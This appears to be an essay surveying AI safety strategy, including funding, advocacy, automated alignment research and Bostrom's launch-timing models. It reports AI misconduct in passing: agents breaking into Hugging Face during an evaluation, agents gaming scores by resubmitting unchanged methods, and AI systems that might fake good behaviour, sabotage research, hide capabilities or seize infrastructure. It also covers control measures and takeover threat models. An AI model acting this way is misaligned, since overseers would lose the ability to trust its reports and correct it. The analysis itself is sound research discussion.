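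Money moves more easily between technical and policy work, but the published figures don't show how funders divide it. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a very large funder in the field. According to Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, Coefficient Giving's AI fund lists grants worth $324.3 million for 2025 and $240.6 million so far for 2026. Coefficient Giving itself reported committing $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building. That exceeds the fund's listed total for the year because the public list omits some grants, so subtracting one figure from the other won't show what policy received. These totals don't establish the plausible claim, often made by supporters of advocacy, that technical work gets much more charitable money.

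A forum commenter predicted that funding would shift further toward technical research if Anthropic sells shares to the public and its newly wealthy employees become the main donors, since they may prefer such research to activism and treaties.

Moving researchers into advocacy has risks too. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, warned in 2024 that the safety community's attempts to gain money and influence can look like a bid for power, and that people resist such bids. If he is right, a researcher who becomes a lobbyist may add to the resistance while losing some credibility as a neutral expert. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

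### Making dangerous power easier to sell

The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that alignment research may also do harm by hastening the arrival of powerful AI. He worries more about the power a superintelligence would give to whoever directs it, whether a person or the machine itself, than about its escaping human control, which is many people's main worry. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he had already pointed out that a perfectly obedient system could do terrible harm on the orders of Vladimir Putin or Aum Shinrikyo.

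Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. Its leaders wanted to bring about an apocalypse and ran programmes to make chemical and biological weapons. Their attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands, far fewer than they had hoped. They lacked the competence to do what they intended, and a superintelligence aligned with its users could give a similar group that competence.

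Nielsen relies on the vulnerable world hypothesis, which Bostrom published in 2019. It holds that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first becomes much better at preventing it. Bostrom had in mind policing that could stop almost any individual and global cooperation that could restrain any state. Nielsen uses a more extreme version, in which the danger is a "recipe for ruin", something cheap and simple enough for a small group to use to kill most of humanity. Bostrom's version also covers technologies that only a rich state could afford.

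Nobody knows of a recipe for ruin. Nielsen's candidates include an engineered virus that combines the worst features of several natural ones, and mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of the normal kind, so immune systems might fail to recognise them. He admits that his belief in the hypothesis depends partly on intuition, and that an acquaintance he greatly respects finds it extremely unlikely. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. In 1900 the great powers could not have threatened humanity's existence. By 1960 they plausibly could, at enormous expense, and biotechnology is now bringing great destructive power within reach of smaller groups.

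Nielsen thinks training AI to refuse dangerous requests would not solve this problem, because other people can undo the training. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt retrained an openly available language model for a few hundred dollars, and it then gave far more help with obtaining pandemic viruses. Armies and intelligence agencies will also want unrestricted systems. Nielsen also argues that building a machine to understand the world is a fixed goal, while people will keep disagreeing about what the machine should refuse to tell them.

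Alignment also makes AI a better product. Nielsen's main example is the training on human preferences that helped ChatGPT succeed. Christiano and his critics had disputed in 2023 how this training affected the pace of AI. Nielsen calls most alignment research "market-supplied safety", because companies will pay for it to satisfy their customers. He believes, though he hopes he is wrong, that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely.

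In *Which Future?*, Nielsen says markets are good at supplying safety when failures are quick and easy to trace. Airlines, for example, lose a great deal of money after a crash, and deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. Markets do badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on third parties, as with air pollution. Nielsen expects much of the harm from superintelligence to be hard to trace in these ways, so he thinks an extra person should nearly always work on the kinds of safety that companies won't pay for, including governance, a slowdown, and technologies that help societies defend themselves.

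Nielsen models this work on fire safety. Societies protect against fire by changing what buildings are made of, installing alarms, and paying for inspectors and firefighters, rather than relying on safer matches. He cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire. Protection against superintelligence could similarly require changes throughout society, most of them outside the AI system.

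Whether alignment research does net harm depends on the sizes of the risks, which Nielsen does not estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without more of this research there is a 20% chance that people lose control of AI. If they keep control, there is a 10% chance that somebody uses it to cause a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding both is 0.80 × 0.90, or 72%. If the research halves the first risk but doubles the second by bringing powerful AI sooner, the chance is 0.90 × 0.80, which is also 72%. If the second risk rises only to 15%, the chance improves to 76.5%. In this example, the research does net harm only if it more than doubles the risk of catastrophic misuse.

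The effect of speed also depends on what people would do with more time. A delay reduces the risk of misuse if governments use it to build defences, but much less if they wait until the systems arrive.

Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who had doubted campaigns for regulation in 2022, replied that a single superintelligence might dominate the world. Its goals would then determine what happened to everyone, so alignment would be the right aim after all. Nielsen answered that he considers alignment only one part of making superintelligence safe, and a part that companies will always supply. He thought alignment research had probably made a single dominant system less likely, but had also brought its arrival closer if it does happen, and he called the issue very complicated.

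Some readers thought Nielsen undervalued what an aligned superintelligence could do. One argued that institutions and defensive technologies are imperfect, so they only buy time, whereas an aligned superintelligence could protect humanity permanently. Another proposed that developers align a superintelligence to a principle such as never developing technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. A superintelligence could presumably foresee the dangers of new technologies, as people sometimes have. Physicists thought of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone discovered fission, and biologists have recognised the danger of mirror bacteria before anyone has made them.

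The same reader noted that AI might kill everyone without inventing anything. If machines ran the world's infrastructure and many ordinary robots, they could coordinate to cut people off from food and other basic needs. The danger would then come from losing control of them, which alignment research addresses directly.

Others doubted that governments would tolerate an AI with the power to protect the world. One reader argued that such a system would have to dissolve existing institutions, which would resist, so a superintelligence aligned to one state or company was more likely. Someone answered that its developers could tell it to preserve existing institutions and intervene only against threats to humanity's survival. Other countries would still have to trust whoever wrote that instruction. Lasting protection by an aligned superintelligence would therefore also require institutional work,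 perhaps including an agreement about who controls it.

Evidence supports parts of Nielsen's case. Esvelt's group showed that safeguards on an open model can be cheap to remove, and human feedback did make chatbots more appealing. This doesn't show that safety research in general speeds up AI much. MIRI's theorems about ideal agents, for example, never improved a chatbot. The existence of a recipe for ruin is a conjecture. The scientists who studied the first steps towards mirror life publicly abandoned that work once they understood the danger, so people can sometimes stop in time, at least when no large industry is pushing them to continue.

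### Standards that only careful companies adopt

Nielsen's complaint concerns research that companies adopt because it helps them. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a forum post, concerns research that slows them down. "P(doom)" is a common shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The argument has four premises:

1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster than companies with less capable AI.
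2. Careful companies, which keep to higher safety standards, develop AI more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, careful companies will adopt more of the standards that outside researchers propose than reckless companies will.

Suppose researchers show that developers should run an extra test before using a new model. If no law requires the test, only careful companies run it. These companies fall behind, investors prefer their rivals, and the rivals use their better AI to improve even faster. As a hypothetical example, suppose a reckless company doubles its capabilities every year while a careful one improves by 80%. After three years, the reckless company is about 1.4 times as capable as the careful one. If new tests cut the careful company's rate to 60%, the reckless company is almost twice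 as capable, and using its better AI to improve faster would widen the gap further.

The post supports its premises with reasoning and a few examples but no data, and its author thinks the second premise may be the weakest. Tests use computing power, and a model that fails one may need expensive retraining. Careful companies may also refuse profitable contracts. The post mentions Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, after which the government designated the company a supply chain risk. But customers may prefer a safer supplier, and a reckless company may have an accident that sets it back. The post also says that the leading companies had similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety, so the gap it predicts had not appeared when it was written.

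The post and Nielsen's essay can't both be right about the same piece of research. Training on human preferences improved products, so companies had a reason to adopt it whether or not they cared about safety. But a long test before release costs money and doesn't make the product more attractive to customers. The post's argument applies only to work like such testing, where a law could make every company bear the same cost.

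Such research may also make the law easier to pass, as Critch argued in 2020, by showing that developers can meet the standard. The post's best scenario combines strong research with strong policy, and its author would prefer to expand advocacy without cutting research budgets. The premises therefore support more advocacy, but they support less research only if advocacy can't grow in any other way.

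### Losing the warning signs

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents joined the attack. A forum author later argued that such incidents change how much charitable safety work achieves, because companies and governments adjust their own efforts in response.

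Part of the argument is that a company spends money on safety until another dollar would help its business just as much if spent on capabilities. If a charity supplies safety work that the company would have paid for, the company can put the savings into capabilities. The author thinks this has mattered more since the break-in, because companies now have stronger commercial reasons to do safety work themselves.

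The author also argues that visible failures worry companies, governments and voters, who respond by putting more effort into safety. As failures become rarer, people worry less and the effort stops growing or declines. The author compares this to a thermostat. But people can respond only to failures they notice, so the effort may settle far below what is needed, for example if an AI system pretends to behave well.

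If charities add 100 units of safety work and everyone else does 70 fewer as a result, the net gain is 30 units. A charity that counts only its own output would overstate its effect more than threefold. A project with no such offset would be the better choice if each unit were worth more than 30% of a unit of safety work.

A simple model shows what determines the offset. Let x be charitable safety work, y the work that everyone else does, and w the number of warning signs. Safety work reduces warning signs, and other people respond to the ones that remain:

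w = a − b(x + y)

y = c × w

Here a is the number of warning signs if nobody did any safety work, b is how many of them one unit of work prevents, and c is how much work each one prompts. Combining the equations gives

y = c(a − bx) ÷ (1 + bc).

Each extra unit of x therefore reduces y by bc ÷ (1 + bc). The offset is 70% when bc is 7/3 and approaches 100% only when bc is very large, so extra safety work always achieves something in this model, though perhaps very little.

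Technical safety work can do harm if the political response to AI risk comes in sudden jumps. If a frightening but survivable incident would lead to a treaty half the time, safety work that lowers the chance of such an incident from 40% to 30% lowers the chance of a treaty by five percentage points. That may be a bad trade if only a treaty could prevent a much worse disaster later.

The forum author takes this possibility seriously and divides the future into three phases. In the first, AI systems are too weak to take over the world even if nobody restrains them. In the second, they could take over if developers did not use control measures, which are safeguards meant to work even when a system is misaligned. In the third, control measures no longer suffice, and the systems must be aligned or accept correction. Ideally, the author would not use control measures in the first phase, so that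 failures remain visible, but would have them working by the second.

This would be very hard to carry out. The author doesn't know when the second phase will begin and thinks it could be soon. Companies would also need time to put the measures in place, and mistiming them by a few months could be catastrophic. There is also a moral objection, because a company's failures harm people outside it, and preventing that harm is part of its job. A company that left a known weakness alone to alarm politicians would risk letting some people be harmed in order to get protection for others.

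Some work largely avoids the offset. Treaty verification, which lets countries check that others are keeping an agreement, does not make today's products behave better, so it leaves the warning signs in place. Companies also have little commercial reason to pay for it. Ambitious alignment research aimed at much more advanced systems has the same advantage. Experiments that demonstrate misalignment are a mixed case, because they alarm people but may also help developers fix a problem before it causes a public incident.

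Explaining incidents makes them more effective as warning signs without causing more of them. A friend of the author who advises German politicians found they were often shocked to hear in detail what had happened at Hugging Face. The author also thinks the world might have been better prepared for pandemics if well-funded groups had been lobbying for preparation before Covid-19, with plans ready to use.

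Advocacy may also be partly offset, because AI companies may respond to campaigns by spending more on lobbying. The author still expects campaigners to gain overall, because the public distrusts technology companies and each extra dollar of lobbying has less effect than the last. But nobody has measured this offset or the one for safety research, so the invented figure of 70% could be too high or too low for either.

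People do respond to failures. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that quickly learned racial slurs from Twitter users, and Nielsen thinks the embarrassment helped push OpenAI and Anthropic to develop safety training. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. In September Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of the company, though an investigation is still far from a law.

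There is much less evidence that people relax when failures become rare. Airlines still take safety very seriously after decades of falling death rates, which suggests that this doesn't have to happen. Inspectors and safety standards stay in place during years with few accidents, while public alarm fades. If AI follows the same pattern, safety research is least likely to weaken the case for rules where governments have already responded to an earlier failure with a lasting requirement.

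## 2025–2026: AI systems begin to do safety research

So far, the arguments about replaceability have concerned people, such as academics or company engineers, who might do the same work anyway. By 2025, AI systems had become plausible replacements too. If an AI system in 2028 can do a year's research in an afternoon, someone who spends 2025 on the same problem may achieve very little. This revives Ord's advice to leave most research on specific risks until later, and the argument applies to experiments as well as theory.

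Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model, in which an extra unit of work is worth half as much when the total doubles, gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that people will do 2,000 researcher-years of safety work and AI systems will add the equivalent of 10,000. The total rises to 12,000, so an extra year of human work is worth

2,000 ÷ 12,000 = 1/6

of what it would have been worth without the AI labour. The field as a whole is much better off. If the problem needs somewhere between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, the AI labour raises the chance of success from about 58% to 77%.

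The one-sixth figure assumes that AI labour is certain to arrive in time and be as good as human labour. If there is a 50% chance of that, the extra year keeps about 58% of its value (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/6). With an 80% chance it keeps a third, and more than half of that comes from the cases in which AI doesn't help. Human researchers therefore have some reason to prefer work that would matter most in those cases.

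The result also depends heavily on when the deadline comes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that if current trends continue until AI does about as much research as people, AI's contribution will grow at least 25-fold a year from then on. At that rate, AI systems that add 400 researcher-years of safety work in one year would add 10,000 in the next. An extra year of human work would keep 83% of its value if the deadline came after the first of those years, but only 16% if it came after the second. The estimate covers all research, however, and companies may use most of the new labour to make AI more capable.

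### What the sum leaves out

The model leaves out serial depth. Even a million AI researchers cannot shorten a series of experiments that each take a month to run, but mathematics has no such delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect larger speedups from AI in fields that rely on pure reasoning or simulation than in fields that need slow experiments. Serial depth was one of the best reasons to start a long theoretical programme early, but it is a weaker reason if AI can do the theoretical work much faster.

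Some human work also makes the AI labour more useful. In the example, a method that improves 10,000 researcher-years of AI work by 1% adds the equivalent of 100 researcher-years. Better ways to check AI-produced research and better choices of problems could both do this, since even fast AI systems add nothing if they work on the wrong problem.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) argues that people should aim first for AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Building such AI should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence directly, and it could then help with the rest. If he is right, human researchers have a much smaller task than MIRI set itself, because they don't have to finish the theory of a safe superintelligence themselves.

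He expects the main difficulty to be telling good research from bad, even when the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. This is easiest when the research aims to change something measurable, such as how often a model lies. It is harder in ordinary science, but experts can repeat an experiment or check a proof, and they have a good record of reaching agreement. What he calls conceptual research can't be checked by measurement, experiment or proof. People can only think and argue about it, as in philosophy, and they often keep disagreeing.

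Carlsmith lists the 2016 paper on logical induction as conceptual research. Open Philanthropy had found it hard to judge the relevance of a handful of MIRI's papers, and a funder that receives ten thousand papers from an AI system will need a better way to judge their relevance.

People trust a colleague's work partly because colleagues are usually trying to get things right. They have less reason to assume this of an AI system. It may write what its evaluators like to hear, and a system with hostile aims might sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues of the UK AI Security Institute, describes how, even without hostile aims, AI-produced research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then release a misaligned system in the belief that they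 had shown it to be safe. More AI labour might not help, because reviewers with the same blind spot will all miss the same mistake.

Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first and using it to improve methods for checking AI work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data. Physicists who don't know the subject would then try to recover those results with the system's help, perhaps by watching two copies of it debate them. Success would be evidence that the method works when the judges are less expert than the system. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building a safe AI researcher will not require major conceptual advances, though he assumes that the full path to superintelligence will.

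A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, suggests that capabilities research may be easier to automate. Companies can ultimately measure capabilities by revenue and try again after a failure, whereas people have to judge alignment by fallible means and may not get a second attempt. If so, AI labour would bring the deadline closer before it contributed much to safety.

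### Ten failures with a score

A study from Anthropic tested the kind of research that is easiest to judge. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten known faults in language models, including deception, inventing facts and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each fault, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

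1. Other agents surveyed the published research, and the five read the survey.
2. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it.
3. After a monitoring program had approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program tested the model. The agent saw the score and tried again.

The agents could not see the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. A method's score was the geometric mean, over three to five tests, of the fraction of the gap it closed between the original model's performance and perfect performance. A method that made no progress on one test therefore scored zero, even if it did well on the others. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

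For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never worked on. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, in almost every case, to conversations where an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

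The difference in cost is easier to interpret. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, excluding the cost of the chips, while one person working for eight hours costs $1,200.

Thirty runs in which the agents started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which they chose their own direction. Both groups had read the same literature, so the experiment shows only that a few hours of new human thinking added little to the published research. Without the literature survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap on one fault instead of 29.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference suggests that earlier human research helped.

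The researchers found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the reported results came from these attempts. The agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, so this is little evidence about a system that did try hard.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a version of the somewhat more capable Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised that version's score on an audit of the ten faults to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The audit covered only those faults, so this doesn't mean that Sonnet had done most of Anthropic's alignment work.

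People had chosen all ten faults and built the tests. If nobody has noticed a fault, an agent has no score to improve. Some faults may also appear only when a system works on its own for days, which makes each test slow. The study is therefore a reason to spend less human time on better fixes for familiar faults and more on finding new faults and working out how to measure them.

### Research questions without a score

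In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and their colleagues, most of them at universities or the UK AI Security Institute, gave AI agents a much less defined task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model's data no longer resemble the data it was trained on. An agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days to write its own paper on each question, with $3,000 to spend on AI use and more for experiments. The original authors then graded the results.

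The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although most of the team's collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The papers were poor, and on a scale of 1 to 6 the team gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the human researchers' own first attempts, but dropped them after small, unconvincing tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. AI reviewers then found many of the faults the human researchers later criticised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

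Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software. That agent found better data and spent its whole budget in just over two days, but otherwise failed in much the same ways.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written them, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the team's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The team could not use Anthropic's strongest model, so newer systems may do better. But the agents' own reviewers never accepted the drafts either, so hostile grading is unlikely to explain the result.

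Opus 4.8 did the main work in both studies, so the difference in results is probably due more to the tasks than to the model. Chen's agents received a reliable score after every attempt, while Kirgis's had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

The figure of one sixth assumes that AI labour can replace every part of human research. Suppose instead that research needs both judgement and engineering, and that the effective amount of work is √(J × E), where J is years of judgement and E is years of engineering. If the value of research is the logarithm of this amount, ½ ln J + ½ ln E, then AI that multiplies E by six leaves the value of an extra year of judgement unchanged and reduces the value of an extra year of engineering to a sixth. The formula is only an illustration, but it suggests that people who can choose good problems and recognise dead ends are harder to replace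 than people who mainly run experiments.

### Has early theory helped?

The agents' methods in Chen's study came from experiments on trained models. To stop a model from agreeing with users' mistakes, 98% of the methods trained it on its own better answers, an approach that built on a 2023 paper. To reduce power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, which built on the 2017 work on human feedback. To counter disguised harmful requests, the agents often edited a direction that interpretability researchers had identified inside the network as controlling refusals.

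None of these methods comes from MIRI's theory of ideal agents. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Carlsmith gives an example of an automated researcher using logical induction or any similar result. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the agents were improving test scores on small models, which the theory was never meant to do. The agents also tended to follow the most common approach in the literature.

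Other early conceptual work seems more likely to be useful. Carlsmith points out that researchers proposed debate between AI systems, and related ways of extending human judgement, before they could test them properly. Researchers can now run experiments on these methods, which are candidates for checking AI-produced research, though he considers how well they will work an open question. He also notes that alignment is a young field, with few examples of good research for AI systems to learn from and few experts to grade their work. More human research would help with both, even where AI later improves on its results.

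### When safety needs the most effort

In *Safety tax functions* (2024), Cotton-Barratt considered how the safety tax changes as a technology advances. This tax is the investment needed to keep the technology safe, as a share of the investment in making it more capable. If researchers find a cheap and lasting solution, the tax falls as the technology advances. Computer security has no lasting solution, because every advance creates new ways to attack. Many technologies fall in between, and their tax peaks and then settles at a lower permanent level.

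Suppose, with invented figures, that total investment in capabilities grows from 1,000 units to 10,000 and then 100,000, and that the total safety investment needed at each stage is 50, 2,000 and 5,000 units. The safety tax is then 5%, 20% and 5%. A developer whose safety investment is always 10% of its capabilities investment has more than enough at the first and third stages but only half of what it needs at the second.

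Cotton-Barratt expects the need for safety work to peak when AI systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If so, AI will probably have to do most of the work at that stage, since a few thousand researcher-years of earlier human work would be only a small part of the very large amount needed. That favours leaving much of the technical research until then. But the systems doing the work would be the ones whose safety was in doubt, and their owners would have to divert a great deal of computing power from products to safety while competing with one another. Laws or agreements could require this, but governments would need to have them in place before the peak.

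The safety tax may be lower if developers can limit it to dangerous tasks. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, a forum post, proposes reserving expensive, very safe AI systems for the tasks that could lead to catastrophe, which it puts at fewer than 1% of the total. If such a system costs 20 times as much to run and handles 1% of tasks, the total cost rises by 19%. Using it for every task would make the total cost 20 times as high. The saving depends on recognising the dangerous tasks in advance, another problem people could usefully work on now.

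### Problems that can't be left to AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some work should wait. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, chemists who search for drugs by hand today make a difference only until that AI arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think most preparation for nanotechnology can wait, but they reject the view that people need only align a superintelligence and then ask it to solve everything else.

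Some problems will arrive before any AI system can be trusted to solve them. For example, a small group might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country. A later, more capable system could not easily restore the balance of power, because the same group would control it.

The chance to deal with some other problems comes before the problems themselves. Governments are already setting rules for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last important one stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Institutions are also slow to change. An AI system may draft a treaty in minutes, but governments can take years to negotiate it, and politicians and company heads usually stay in their jobs for years. Officials also need time to learn about AI, and many who handle sensitive work cannot easily use the best models.

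Uncertainty about who will reach superintelligence first can make agreement easier. Suppose the United States and China each think they have some chance of getting there first. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's later resources to a 20% chance of controlling them all, so they could agree in advance to share. Once one side has won, it has little reason to offer anything. The winner might also be strong enough to break its promise, so countries would need ways to verify and enforce the agreement before either side got that far ahead.

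These arguments imply that institutional work becomes more valuable relative to technical work. If a year of technical research was worth three times as much as a year of institutional work, and AI labour cuts the value of the technical year to a sixth but leaves the other unchanged, the institutional year becomes worth twice as much as the technical one. AI can also do some policy research, so the real change is probably smaller. Nearsightedness is still a reason to develop competent officials and working relationships before writing detailed rules.

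## 2026: the costs of carrying on, slowing down and waiting

If almost any one person does nothing in 2026, developers will still go on making AI more capable. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the best model scored 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142.3 in December 2024 (o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was slightly larger than the rise from GPT-4 to o1, but took 13 months instead of 21. At the recent pace of 14 to 16 points a year, someone who waits a year before acting will face models nearly as far ahead of today's as o1 was ahead of GPT-4.

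The baseline could also speed up by itself. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, so they are only a rough guide.

### Why no developer wants to stop alone

Aguirre, who calls this race humanity's "implicit choice", thinks the people running it cannot easily leave it. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of the same essay, he gives four ways the race could end:

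1. An agreement or an outside force stops it.
2. One side builds a powerful AGI first and uses it to stop the others.
3. The rivals destroy one another's ability to race.
4. Several sides reach superintelligence at about the same time.

Whenever someone proposes caution, each side answers that its rivals would rush ahead. But winning the race is dangerous too, because nuclear-armed states that expected to lose permanently would have a reason to attack first, perhaps by sabotaging training runs or chip factories. If several sides reach superintelligence together, Aguirre expects them to lose control of it, since racing leaves little time for careful work. He therefore finds it acceptable only for the race to end through an agreement or an outside force.

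Governments have a strong motive to attack if they think a winner's lead will be permanent. If they expect to catch up within months, they have much less reason to risk a war, but also less reason to agree to stop.

Aguirre wants governments to limit the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI. He also wants developers to be strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Systems that lack at least one of the three would face lighter rules. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so he thinks governments could enforce the limits through those companies. He admits that the political will is missing.

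He also argues that AI tools short of AGI could transform medicine and speed up science. If he is right, stopping short of superintelligence would mean giving up much less than advocates of building it fear.

### Counting the deaths during a delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, treats those lost benefits as the main drawback of waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The paper counts only people who are alive now, unlike *Astronomical Waste*, his 2003 argument for putting safety before speed.

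His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. Let L₀ be the years people have left on average without superintelligence, L₁ the years they can expect if it goes well, and x the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Never launching gives L₀ years. Launching gives (1 − x) × L₁ years, which is more if

x < 1 − L₀ ÷ L₁.

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, roughly the gap between world life expectancy at birth and the median age. For L₁, he assumes everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live about 1,400 years on average. Launching then raises life expectancy as long as the risk is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%.

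The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on how much longer people would live and how much they value distant years. Bostrom calculates that the limit falls to 33.3% if people could expect only 60 more years. Most of the other limits below come from applying his condition to combinations of assumptions he did not use. At a 3% discount rate, a year of life counts for about 3% less for each year of waiting.

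| Years people expect if the launch goes well | Highest risk, no discounting | Highest risk, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 44.2% |
| 1,400 with a 10% chance, otherwise 40 | 77.3% | 7.3% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 15.2% |

Someone who discounts the future and doubts that superintelligence would end ageing therefore gets a very different answer using the same formula. Bostrom has since said that the 97% figure shows only under what conditions launching raises life expectancy, not how much risk is acceptable.

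### How long to wait

People can also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom's next model assumes that the risk falls by a constant fraction each year, while some people die before they can benefit. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and people should launch when the risk reaches 18.6%. That takes 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50% and 13.8 years if it starts at 80%. The starting risk affects how long people should wait, but not how much risk they should accept at launch.

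The formula reproduces all but one of the delays that Bostrom published for this model. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists a delay of 14.3 years, the same as for a starting risk of 80%, but the formula gives 31.4 years.

The model gives a strong reason to do safety research. With a 50% risk, launching at once gives an expected 700 years of life. Waiting 9.4 years while the risk falls by 10% a year raises this to about 910. If better research made the risk fall by 20% a year instead, people should launch sooner, after 7.3 years, and at a lower risk of 9.8%, with an expected 1,060 years or so of life. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, it would be best in the model to launch immediately at 50%, because waiting would reduce the risk too little to justify the delay.

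Assuming a constant death rate overstates the harm of short delays. With a life expectancy of 40 years, it implies that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of eight billion people. The real rate is lower because most people alive now are fairly young. With a death rate of 0.8%, the formula gives an optimal launch risk of about 6% rather than 19%, reached after roughly 20 years instead of 9.4. The death rate would rise during those years as today's population aged, so the best delay is between 9.4 and 20 years.

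A rougher comparison counts only deaths. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 80 million of the eight billion people alive today. Delaying superintelligence by a year would result in at most 62 million deaths, and fewer if superintelligence takes time to cure anything. That reduction in risk is worth a delay of at least 15 months. In *Astronomical Waste*, which counted future people, it was worth a delay of more than ten million years.

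The best launch date also varies from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so she gains no extra years by hurrying. Someone with a 10% chance of dying each year should accept a launch risk of about 48%, if that risk is falling by 10% a year. Bostrom adds that people with miserable lives have less to lose and more to gain, so a policy that prioritises the worst off should favour an earlier launch.

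Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a system that is ready to launch but unreleased. Until then, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. A 20% risk would fall to about 14% after 0.3 years and 10.5% after 1.3 years, which is the optimal launch time in this version of the model.

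These rates are assumptions, though they fit the experience of the theorists who had no advanced system to study. The advice also requires developers to recognise the last safe moment to stop. A dangerous system might act before its official launch and might hide how capable it is. Bostrom also models safety tests and finds that they help people decide when to launch, but he notes that their value depends on whether decision-makers act on the results.

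### Who counts, and who gave consent

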